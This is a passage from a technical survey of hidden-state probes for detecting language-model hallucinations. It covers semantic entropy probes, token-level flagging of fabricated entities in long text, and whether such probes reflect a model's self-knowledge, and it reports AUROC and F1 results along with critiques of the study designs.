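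Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, separate the two abilities by also reporting a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. A question-only probe scores exactly 0.5 on this measure. They re-ran ACT-ViT, a detector that reads hidden states across the model's layers and the answer's tokens, and HARP, a small network that reads the final layer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, ACT-ViT's within-question AUROC was lower than its ordinary AUROC, at 0.785 against 0.854 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.835 against 0.891 with Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was larger for HARP, at 0.678 against 0.775 with Qwen and 0.678 against 0.796 with Llama. On TyDiQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the two measures differed by less than 0.03.

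Detectors that see the answer therefore detect errors, though part of their usual score on TruthfulQA may come from recognizing questions the model is likely to get wrong. The usual and within-question scores are not exactly comparable, because the within-question score leaves out every question whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

A question can also be hard for everyone or hard only for a particular model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these cases using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions it could answer, whereas a measure of general difficulty alone would have been higher on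 the same set for both models. P(IK) therefore carries some information about the individual model, but a difference of about 0.06 is small for sets of questions chosen to bring it out.

Mrykhin and Malykh found different evidence that probes don't rely only on a model's information about itself. They trained a detector on each model's own trivia answers, then applied it to the other models' answers. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, usually outperformed the others no matter which model had generated the answers. A probe that reads a finished answer probably uses information about the subject encoded in the model it is built on.

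Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their detector can tell when the model lacks knowledge but cannot detect errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning. They didn't test this separately for each kind of error, but their claim is consistent with what Orgad and colleagues found about repeated mistakes.

### Whether larger probes help

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* that elaborate probes are mostly unnecessary. Their preferred probe is logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages it from fitting noise in the thousands of entries of a hidden state. It averaged an AUROC of 0.952 across three models and three datasets, and none of twelve more complex designs did better. Lee and colleagues built those twelve designs themselves to test particular ideas about the signal, rather than taking them from published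 work. In a separate test, a network with a middle layer of 256 units came within 0.002 of the linear probe in every setting.

They attribute the result to a "mean shift", the same difference between average hidden states that Marks and Tegmark used as their probe. Scoring items along this single direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduced detection to chance, at 0.499. The drop to chance is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the two averages coincide, a linear probe fits its training data best by setting every weight to zero, whatever other structure the hidden states contain. The near tie with the small network is more informative, because a network could have used that other structure.

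The larger problem is that this study used prewritten factual and hallucinated answers. One dataset, FaithDial, also concerns replies that a given source does not support. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues tested the direction learned from prewritten answers on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated to 817 TruthfulQA questions. It scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and was almost at right angles to the direction for generated answers. They therefore limit their claims to prewritten answers. The pilot doesn't show whether a linear probe trained on generated answers would work well enough.

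The same caution applies to their test of Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), which *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduced for a model's own responses. CLAP compresses a token's hidden state from each layer and uses an attention module to weight the layers. On the supplied answers it scored 0.928, below the 0.952 of the linear probe on the best single layer. Averaging the outputs of linear probes on five good layers gave 0.954.

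On answers that models generated themselves, more elaborate methods have generally done better than plain linear probes. PEP's AUROC was higher than the linear probe's by 0.027 to 0.113 in eight of nine settings, and in the ninth the difference was too small to show which was better. With Qwen3-8B on trivia, PEP raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856. Some of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh gave their linear probe a mild penalty on large weights, and Lee and colleagues found that making the same penalty a thousand times stronger raised the AUROC of linear probes by 0.02 to 0.03 on their data. That would account for the smallest of PEP's gains but not for the largest. PEP is also slow to train, taking 85 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K.

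ACT-ViT uses the most of the model's hidden states. It arranges them in a grid of layers by tokens, shrinks the grid to a fixed size, and processes it with a type of network designed for images. When Sharma and colleagues re-ran it on two models and four question sets, it beat HARP's small network in all eight settings, by 2 to 11 points. Their own method, LOTUS, beat ACT-ViT in six of the eight. LOTUS also uses many layers and all the answer's tokens, but it reduces their hidden states to 896 summary numbers and passes those to a random forest, a standard classifier made of decision trees. For 99,600 trivia answers, LOTUS stored about 30 gigabytes of hidden states, while ACT-ViT stored 106 to 122.

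ACT-ViT's advantage over HARP thus seems to come mainly from how much of the model it reads, and less from the sophistication of its classifier. Two other results fit this view. Bhatnagar and colleagues gained only 0.8 points of AUROC when they replaced a simple network on the question's last token with a transformer that read all of the question's tokens. In *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA's small network from 2023 averaged 0.878 over twelve models, and a newer method that compares layers averaged 0.879. Sharma and colleagues did not include a well-regularized linear probe on the exact answer tokens, which would have been the most useful comparison for ACT-ViT.

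PEP's advantage did not carry over reliably to new tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh trained both methods on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, using Gemma-3-12B. PEP scored 0.625 on trivia, against 0.549 for the linear probe, but did worse than the linear probe on GSM8K (0.516 against 0.568). Both were close to chance on the medical questions (0.527 for PEP and 0.512 for the linear probe).

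## Probes trained to predict semantic entropy

Accuracy probes need graded answers for training and often transfer poorly to new tasks. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to solve both problems by instead training a probe to predict how much a model's answers would vary in meaning if someone asked it the same question ten times. Semantic entropy measures this variation without checking whether the answers are true, so training requires no reference answers. The researchers defined hallucinations as answers that are false about the world, and used reference answers only to test how well the probe detects them.

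### Computing semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. The idea is that a model will keep answering Paris if it knows the capital of France, but may answer Naples, then Rome, then Berlin if it doesn't. Token probabilities don't show this difference directly, because a model can divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing.

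Kossen and colleagues calculate it in three steps. First, the model writes ten answers at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets it sometimes choose less probable tokens. Second, another language model helps sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "She was born in March 1947" entails "She was born in 1947", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those two answers go into separate groups. The third step takes p, the share of the ten answers in each group, and computes

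H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If all ten answers fall into one group, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0. If the groups contain 6, 3 and 1 answers, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.90 nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

Each share is the group's size divided by the number of samples. Kossen and colleagues' printed formula divides by the number of groups instead. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, that would give "shares" of 2, 1 and 1/3 and an entropy of −1.02, but entropy cannot be negative. This is presumably a misprint, since the average entropies they report are possible values. *ShED-HD* (2025), a paper on lightweight hallucination detection, repeats the formula.

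Ten samples can also miss rarer answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that typical sample sizes underestimate entropy. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its true entropy is 0.33 nats, but there is a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree and give an estimate of 0.

The definition of "same meaning" depends on the task. For programming problems, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups programs by what they do, using symbolic execution, which analyses a program's behaviour over many possible inputs at once. The paper then trains probes to predict the resulting entropy.

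### Training the probe

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues have the model write its most probable answer and store the hidden states. They then sample ten more answers, compute their semantic entropy, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from a stored hidden state whether the entropy is high or low. They use 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for longer ones. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model.

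The researchers tried two token positions: the last token of the question and the last token of the answer, which comes just before the end-of-text marker.

The threshold between high and low entropy labels is the one that makes each class as uniform as possible. It minimizes the sum of the squared distances between each question's entropy and the average of its class. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8. A threshold between 0.3 and 1.5 gives class averages of 0.15 and 1.65 and a total squared distance of 0.09, while a threshold between 0 and 0.3 gives a total of 1.26. Putting half the questions in each class worked almost as well as this method.

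For longer answers from Llama-2-70B, the researchers also dropped training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy, which made the two classes more distinct. This helped the entropy probe slightly but not the accuracy probe they compared it with, so they left the accuracy probe's training data unfiltered.

Since the labels come from the model's own answers, the probe could be trained on any suitable set of questions, including ones written by another model. But the probe estimates the probability that entropy is high, not that the answer is wrong, so someone who wants to flag answers at a 10% false-positive rate would still need some graded answers to set the threshold.

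### Predicting entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on short answers from four models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini) to questions from four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ Open, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The models normally saw only the question, without the passage that contains the answer. Probes on the last token of the answer separated high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and generally did better in later layers. Probes on the last token of the question did only slightly worse.

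They also tested the probes on full-sentence answers from Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, which were about 100 characters long instead of 15. The probes still predicted entropy well, but their AUROC more often peaked in a middle layer. They suggest that the last layers mostly work on predicting the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer.

Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, where the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers. The authors believe this probe may largely have been recognising yes-or-no questions, which are common in BioASQ and tend to produce low entropy because they allow few different meanings.

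To check that the probes were tracking entropy and not an accidental feature of the questions, the researchers added the passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores, which had clustered around a 0.9 probability of high entropy, also fell, even though the probe had never been trained on questions with passages. Elsewhere, the paper gives a accuracy of 64.8%, not 26%, for the same model and dataset, so this test may have used a different prompt. The researchers also didn't run a control with an irrelevant passage, which would have shown whether the probe was responding to the answer or just to the extra text.

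### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Predicting entropy is useful for detecting hallucinations only if entropy correlates with error. On new questions from the datasets used in training, Kossen and colleagues found that entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as accuracy probes, even though the entropy probes were trained without labels for which answers were correct. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points in favor of the entropy probes to 2.0 points in favor of the accuracy probes.

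The entropy probes did better on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained each probe on one dataset, tested it on the other three, and averaged the results. Both kinds of probe took the hidden states from five neighbouring layers together as input. The researchers chose these layers separately for each kind, based on performance on familiar tasks.

| Model | Answers | Layers read by entropy probe | Layers read by accuracy probe | Entropy probe's lead on unseen tasks, in AUROC points |
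|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 28–32 | 12–16 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 21–25 | 25–29 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 28–32 | 18–22 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | 76–80 | 75–79 | 7.9 ± 3.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | Long | 74–78 | 76–80 | 2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Long | 76–80 | 31–35 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The paper's results include two rows for Llama-2-70B, with no label showing which is for short answers. The row order in a companion table implies that the 7.9-point lead is for short answers and the 2.2-point lead is for long ones. If so, entropy probes led by 7.7 to 10.5 points on short answers and by 2.2 and 6.2 points on long ones.

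The entropy probe's lead could also come from the layers it read rather than its labels, because it read much later layers than the accuracy probe in three of the table's six rows. But it still led by 7.9 points on short answers from Llama-2-70B, where the two probes read almost the same layers. It was also consistently ahead on unseen tasks when the two were compared layer by layer for Llama-2-7B.

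The entropy probes' lead over accuracy probes was especially large on BioASQ, the dataset with yes-or-no questions. A probe that gives these questions low entropy scores would also tend to rank their answers as less likely to be wrong, which is reasonable when only two answers are possible. Part of the average lead may therefore come from recognising the question type. The entropy probes were still less accurate than computing semantic entropy by sampling.

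### Why entropy probes might transfer better

Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so the model's hidden states should encode entropy more clearly than correctness, which also depends on outside facts and imperfect grading. As evidence, they show that on familiar tasks, entropy probes predicted entropy with a higher AUROC than accuracy probes predicted accuracy.

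This shows that entropy is easier to predict, but not that entropy probes transfer better for that reason. Entropy is easier to predict partly because of the form of the question, as with BioASQ. And if noisy labels were the accuracy probe's main problem, it should also do worse than the entropy probe on familiar tasks, where the two are nearly tied. However, the entropy probe may have its own disadvantage, because entropy is an imperfect guide to error, and the two disadvantages may cancel out on familiar tasks.

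The results for Llama-2-70B suggest that noise may still play some part. Short answers were graded by word overlap with the reference, which can fail a correct answer that is worded differently. GPT-4 graded the long answers, and the entropy probe's lead on those was much smaller. This is only weak evidence, because the amount of training data, the filtering and the length of the answers also changed.

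The second explanation is that accuracy probes learn features specific to the training dataset, such as a subject the model usually gets wrong. These features help on new questions from the same dataset but not elsewhere, which matches the results. This explanation also fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that accuracy probes seldom transfer well between tasks that require different skills.

The second explanation therefore has more support, but it also makes the result less general. A probe trained on a single dataset can learn that dataset's peculiarities, and Kadavath and colleagues improved transfer to school mathematics by adding more tasks to the training data. An accuracy probe trained on more varied labels might do as well as a semantic entropy probe. It is unclear whether Kossen and colleagues tested this. According to the captions of their layer-by-layer plots, they trained on all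 the datasets except the one used for testing, but according to the main text, the same experiment trained on one dataset and tested on the rest.

### Tests on newer models

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran the best replication, in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They trained entropy and accuracy probes on four newer models, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, one of which contains medical exam questions rewritten to need open-ended answers. Both probes read the last token before the answer, and they chose the best layer for each probe using only training data. Each cell gives the entropy probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers, followed by the accuracy probe's.

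| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.723, 0.813 | 0.697, 0.669 | 0.626, 0.642 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.779, 0.888 | 0.622, 0.709 | 0.643, 0.671 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.748, 0.752 | 0.776, 0.746 | 0.634, 0.755 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.729, 0.750 | 0.798, 0.759 | 0.539, 0.569 |

The accuracy probe scored higher in nine of the twelve settings, and its average lead across all twelve was about 3 points. The entropy probe scored higher in the other three, all on BioASQ, where yes-or-no questions may again have helped it. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the differences could be due to chance. These results are slightly less favorable to entropy probes than the near tie in 2024, but they support the claim that a probe trained without correct answers can detect errors on familiar tasks.

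Phillips and colleagues also combined the two probes' scores in a second logistic regression. Compared with the accuracy probe alone, this raised the average AUROC by about 2 points on TriviaQA, 1 point on BioASQ and less than half a point on the medical questions. Someone who already has graded answers from the right task would therefore gain little by adding an entropy probe. The entropy probe's main advantage was supposed to be on unfamiliar tasks, but the study tested each probe only on questions from the same dataset as its training data, and all four models were small.

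Other recent work provides less direct evidence. *PARALLAX* reported near-chance detection with its own version of a semantic entropy probe, a small neural network that reads hidden states averaged over the response. The "Semantic Entropy Probe" in *OpenHalDet* is an accuracy probe despite its name. It is trained on labels that mark answers as correct or hallucinated, so its results neither confirm nor contradict those of Kossen and colleagues.

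Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, used entropy probes to detect the other kind of hallucination, text that a retrieved source does not support. The system builds on an earlier detector, ReDeEP, which estimates how much a model relies on the source and how much on its own stored knowledge. *SEReDeEP* compares the probe's score for each new token with its scores for the parts of the source that the model attends to most. It also measures how much the score changes when a feed-forward network processes the hidden state. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than ReDeEP's, but also changed the formulas that combine the measurements, so the probes may not account for all of the gain.

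### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten matching correct answers. Sampling more answers would not help if the model always repeats the error. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy learns to give such errors low scores, and the better it predicts entropy, the more reliably it will miss them.

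Popular misconceptions probably cause some of the errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computed semantic entropy from five samples per question on TruthfulQA and found an average of 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the probes in the same study.

The problem also appears on ordinary trivia. Phillips and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B's answers to many TriviaQA questions had almost no semantic entropy, and that these included both right and wrong answers. They call the wrong ones "confidently wrong". Better models may not avoid the problem. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of the Bielik models at several sizes, found that larger ones answered more consistently about entities they knew, even when the answer they repeated contained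 a fabricated detail.

High entropy can also mislead, because some questions have many correct answers. Asked to name a river in France, a model that knows the subject well could give ten different correct answers and still get a high score. Trivia datasets mostly avoid this because their questions usually have one accepted answer, but users' questions often don't.

Accuracy probes are more likely to catch repeated errors, because their training labels mark those answers as wrong. In the Qwen3 results, the accuracy probe often gave higher risk scores to wrong answers with zero entropy. This advantage may be limited, because Orgad and colleagues found that repeated mistakes are hard to recognise from hidden states.

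## Experiments on long text: flagging fabricated entities token by token

A single label is usually enough for a trivia answer, which tends to make one claim, but a biography makes dozens. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 ChatGPT-written biographies into 18,785 short units, such as a date, a place name or the phrase "strategic thinking". About 15% of the units were factually false, so an average biography has 120 units, 18 of them false. If the whole biography were labeled "hallucinated", a reader couldn't tell which 18 units to distrust, and a probe trained on such labels would learn from the other 102 units as if they were errors.

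HalluEntity, a dataset by Yeh and colleagues, includes the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia," which gets the date right but the place wrong. To label such errors, they started with an earlier collection that splits each biography into single facts and marks each one true or false. GPT-4o matched these facts to words in the original text, and the researchers checked the matches by hand. They tested five scores based on token probabilities, not probes. With Llama3-8B, the best score had an AUROC of 0.78, and at its best threshold only 38% of its flags were correct.

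### Details that a source does not support

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues had already trained probes to score every token for the other kind of hallucination, text that the source in the prompt does not support. They had Llama-2-13b summarize news articles, continue conversations using a sentence of background knowledge, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest span that would have to change to make each response faithful. For example, the forecast in one article included "six to nine hurricanes", but the summary gave "six to 11".

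The researchers compared the linear probe with an attention-pooling probe, which reads a weighted average of the hidden states of all the response's tokens so far. They also combined the probes from every layer into an ensemble. Because the annotators often disagreed about where a span began and ended, the researchers gave partial credit. Recall is the average share of each marked span that the probe flagged, and precision is the average share of each flagged span that the annotators marked. If the annotators marked "six to 11" and the probe flagged only "11", precision would be 1 and recall would be one third, counting in words. The table gives the F1 score.

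| Method | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, tuned to do as well as possible | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Attention-pooling probes, all layers combined | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Expert human | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The probes score highest on dialogue, but those scores are the least informative because random guessing already gets 0.75. The results on restaurant descriptions are better evidence that the probes can locate errors.

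On news summaries, the probes beat a professional annotator, who had to check each summary against a long article. This doesn't show that the probes are better at finding errors in general. The reference labels came from three other annotators, who agreed with each other only moderately. The professional could look at the training labels, but the probes were trained on thousands of them and may have learned those three annotators' habits.

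The probes' performance also depended heavily on the kind of error they were trained on. CH-Wang and colleagues made a second set of errors by editing either the reference response or the source it was supposed to follow. When the task was to detect whether a restaurant description contained any error, probes trained on edited examples scored an F1 of 0.71 on the model's own errors, no better than random guessing, while probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90. For summaries, a probe trained on the model's own errors scored 0.75 on those errors but only 0.17 on edited ones. Probes also transferred poorly from one task to another. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that training on many more tasks might help, but also say that hallucinations may have no consistent signal.

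### Collecting and labeling fabricated entities

Obeso and colleagues returned to errors about the world, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They needed text with many checkable details, some of them wrong. An existing set of 2,280 prompts, LongFact, often led to vague answers, so they wrote a set ten times larger, LongFact++. Most of its prompts are questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses replicate their DNA. The rest ask for biographies, research summaries with citations, and the facts of landmark American court cases. The researchers avoided less famous cases because models often refused to discuss them. They also told the models to include as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible, so the responses probably contain more fabricated details than ordinary conversations do.

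Claude 4 Sonnet then labeled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". It was instructed to judge whether an entity was correct in context, so a real town would count as an error if it was the wrong birthplace. The researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail that Claude could not confirm counts as a hallucination. They discarded any span that did not match the response word for word, because Claude sometimes "corrected" claims the response had never made.

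Labeling cost about $0.70 per response, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long responses in the main training set. The set also included about 3,000 trivia answers.

The 84% agreement with a human checker was measured on only 50 labels, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger test, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 subtle errors, such as wrong dates. The labeling process caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. Claude correctly labeled every span it extracted that contained a planted error, and missed the other 175 errors because it never extracted them. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

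Because most entities are correct, even a fairly low rate of false flags can make many of the "hallucinated" labels wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 extracted entities are fabricated. If Claude flags all 200 along with 15.8% of the other 800, about 126 of its 326 "hallucinated" labels, or 39%, will be wrong. Yet 87% of all its labels would still be correct, close to the agreement found in the human check. Some of a probe's apparent misses may therefore be correct entities that Claude mislabeled. Relabeling 224 of the test responses with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which model did the labeling, although both could make the same mistakes.

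### Training on the highest score in a span

Each token takes the label of the span that contains it, even when only part of the span is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last token, "02". Training a probe to give high scores to "born" and "in" as well would teach it to flag harmless words.

Obeso and colleagues therefore use a training loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (sum of token penalties) + ω × (sum of span penalties)

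The token penalty is the usual one for a linear probe. The span penalty has the same form but uses the highest score of any token in the span. Tokens inside an extracted span count ten times as much as others in the token penalty. Without this weighting, ordinary words would dominate that penalty, and the probe would be heavily penalized for flagging errors that Claude had missed.

Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If the year is wrong, the four token penalties add up to 6.3 before weighting, and almost all of that comes from the three harmless tokens. The span penalty is only 0.1, because one high score in the span is enough. If the year is right, the same scores give a span penalty of 2.3, because every token in a correct span should score low.

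The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first, every token helps adjust the probe, which keeps training stable. Later, the span penalty dominates, so the probe can rely mainly on the most informative token.

### Results on long answers, medical questions and mathematics

The main results for Llama-3.3-70B come from probes that read layer 76 of 80, with recall measured at 10% false positives.

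| Test set | Linear probe, AUROC | Linear probe, recall | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.867 | 65% | 0.905 | 72% |
| LongFact++ | 0.894 | 70% | 0.927 | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.873 | 65% | 0.906 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 86% | 0.983 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.864 | 69% | 0.875 | 65% |

On LongFact, the linear probe missed about a third of the entities labeled as fabricated, and the LoRA probe missed a little over a quarter. Both did much better than detectors based on token probabilities or repeated sampling, none of which scored above 0.72 on that set. The trivia scores are higher partly because the researchers removed borderline cases, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times.

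Probes for three other models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, performed similarly after training on only 2,000 labeled responses per model. On LongFact, the linear probes scored 0.82 to 0.85 and the LoRA probes 0.87 to 0.89. Labeling that much text would cost about $1,400, so a team could afford to train a probe for a new model.

The probes performed no worse on HealthBench, whose questions were not used in training. But LongFact++ already covers medicine, and Claude labeled both sets in the same way, so HealthBench tests the probes on new questions more than on a new subject.

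The mathematics result is more surprising because the training data marked only fabricated entities. A solution has no entities to score, so the researchers gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens and tested whether this predicted a wrong final answer. Length could explain some of the result, since longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score and harder problems probably need longer solutions. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because token entropy and perplexity, two measures of the model's uncertainty about its next token, had the same advantage and scored only 0.69 and 0.78.

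The long-text scores have a similar weakness because they compare entities across all responses. A probe can do well partly by scoring all details about an obscure scientist higher than those about a famous one, but a user reading one biography needs it to pick out the wrong details within that biography. For short answers, Sharma and colleagues separated these two abilities by comparing only answers to the same question. The equivalent for long text would be an AUROC that compares only entities from the same response.

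Entity type, at least, doesn't explain the scores. Obeso and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each type, such as people, dates and organizations, and found no large differences. A probe that had only learned that dates are more likely to be fabricated than people would have scored near chance within each type.

### How the LoRA probe changes the model

Obeso and colleagues measured how much the LoRA probe's adapters change what the smaller Llama-3.1-8B writes. They used GPT-4.1 to compare the altered model's answers with the original model's on a set of difficult user requests. A win rate of 50% means GPT-4.1 had no overall preference. They also tested both models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

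| Probe | Win rate against the original model | MMLU accuracy | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (model unchanged) | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no protection of the model's output | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, default setting | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, strong penalty for changed output | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The default setting, which most of the paper's experiments used, clearly made the model worse. The setting in the last row adds a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. The penalty removed the damage and lowered AUROC by only 0.004, and the authors recommend it. They did not repeat the measurement on the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating text with the adapters switched off and running the probe in a second pass would also avoid the problem, but it would roughly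 double the amount of text the model has to process.

### From short answers to long text

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on trivia answers, which are far easier to label than long responses, also works on long text. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B using either short answers or long responses, and varied the number of training examples.

Probes trained on long text did almost as well on trivia as those trained on trivia, trailing by less than 0.05 in AUROC. On long text, the probes trained on trivia trailed those trained on long text by about 0.10. Training on more trivia questions improved their scores on long text but did not close the gap.

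One likely reason is that a trivia probe can succeed by detecting hard questions. That helps less in a long response, where true and false details follow from the same prompt. A trivia probe is also trained only on answers to questions, but in long text it has to classify citations, quantities and dates in the middle of a paragraph. Most of the published evidence on hallucination probes comes from short answers, and high scores on these are likely to overstate how well the same probes would work on long responses.

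### Finding where an error begins

Later work also scores each token. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates detectors by precision and recall over all tokens. This is stricter in one respect than the evaluation by Obeso and colleagues, who score only the entities that Claude extracted. Their evaluation doesn't penalize false alarms on ordinary words, even though these would annoy users.

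In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) set detectors the harder task of labeling the first token of each hallucinated span separately from the tokens that continue it. They took hidden states from ten parts of the model and tried five classifiers, from a simple network that judges each token alone to a version of BERT that reads the whole sequence.

In answers from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, only 2.4% of tokens began a hallucinated span. The simple network had an AUROC of 0.90 for finding these tokens, but at its chosen threshold only 32% of its flags were right and it found 39% of the starting tokens. The BERT version raised precision to 54% but found only 23% of them. F1 was higher for tokens that continued a hallucinated span, reaching 0.80 for another small model, TinyLlama. Flagging every token in that test would have scored 0.73, because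 57% of the tokens continued a hallucinated span.

### Fact-checking or self-knowledge

Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models and found that each probe worked almost as well on text from the other four models as on text from its own. The probe's model read the finished text, so the probe never had access to the writer's hidden states, yet its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Researchers often describe a hallucination probe as a way to find out whether a model "knows" that it is making something up, and if so, a probe should work best on the model that wrote the text. The source of the training data also made little difference. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether it was trained on Mistral's responses or Llama-3.1-8B's.

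These results suggest that the probe relies mostly on what the reading model has learned about the subject. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, as expected if larger models have learned more, though the larger models also had larger adapters. Mrykhin and Malykh found the same advantage for a larger model on short answers.

But the transfer has another possible explanation. Language models train on much of the same text and lack many of the same facts. If neither the writer nor the reader has learned a scientist's birth year, the reader's hidden states may reflect its own uncertainty, and a probe could use this to flag the writer's guess. The probe would then still be detecting missing knowledge, but the reader's rather than the writer's.

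In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a test to help separate shared knowledge from private knowledge. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using end-of-question hidden states from either that model or another model reading the same question. On complete test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no reliable advantage. However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so information that predicted whether one model would be correct usually predicted the same for the other.

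The researchers then looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own hidden states now did better than probes on the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the other probes' AUROC and a perfect score. The advantage appeared about a third of the way through the layers and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. There was no advantage on mathematics, even in this subset.

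So models have a little private information about what they can recall. The 5% probably overstates how useful it is in practice, because on questions where the two models differ, any sign that the other model will succeed pushes its probe toward the wrong prediction. Ashuach and colleagues also read the hidden state before the model had answered, whereas Obeso and colleagues' probes read the entity itself, which gives an outside model much more to check. The private share of the signal could therefore be even smaller in long text, though the experiment didn't test that.

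Results on text with a source are less informative about self-knowledge. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 detected the 13-billion version's errors about as well as its own probes did. Gupta and Buscaldi report that SmolLM2 could match or beat the larger Mistral-7B at finding where Mistral's hallucinations began. Both tasks, however, involve comparing a response with a passage, and any model that reads both can attempt this without knowing what the model that wrote the response knew. The second result is also fragile, because it rests on 57 starting tokens and one training run, and Mistral's own hidden states did better with two of the five classifiers.

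A probe may also rely on patterns in the text, without checking facts or drawing on the model's self-knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes on generated answers. In long text, one such cue is a word's position in the sentence. In HalluEntity, the hallucination rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. A probe that had learned such patterns would transfer easily between models, because the patterns are in the text.

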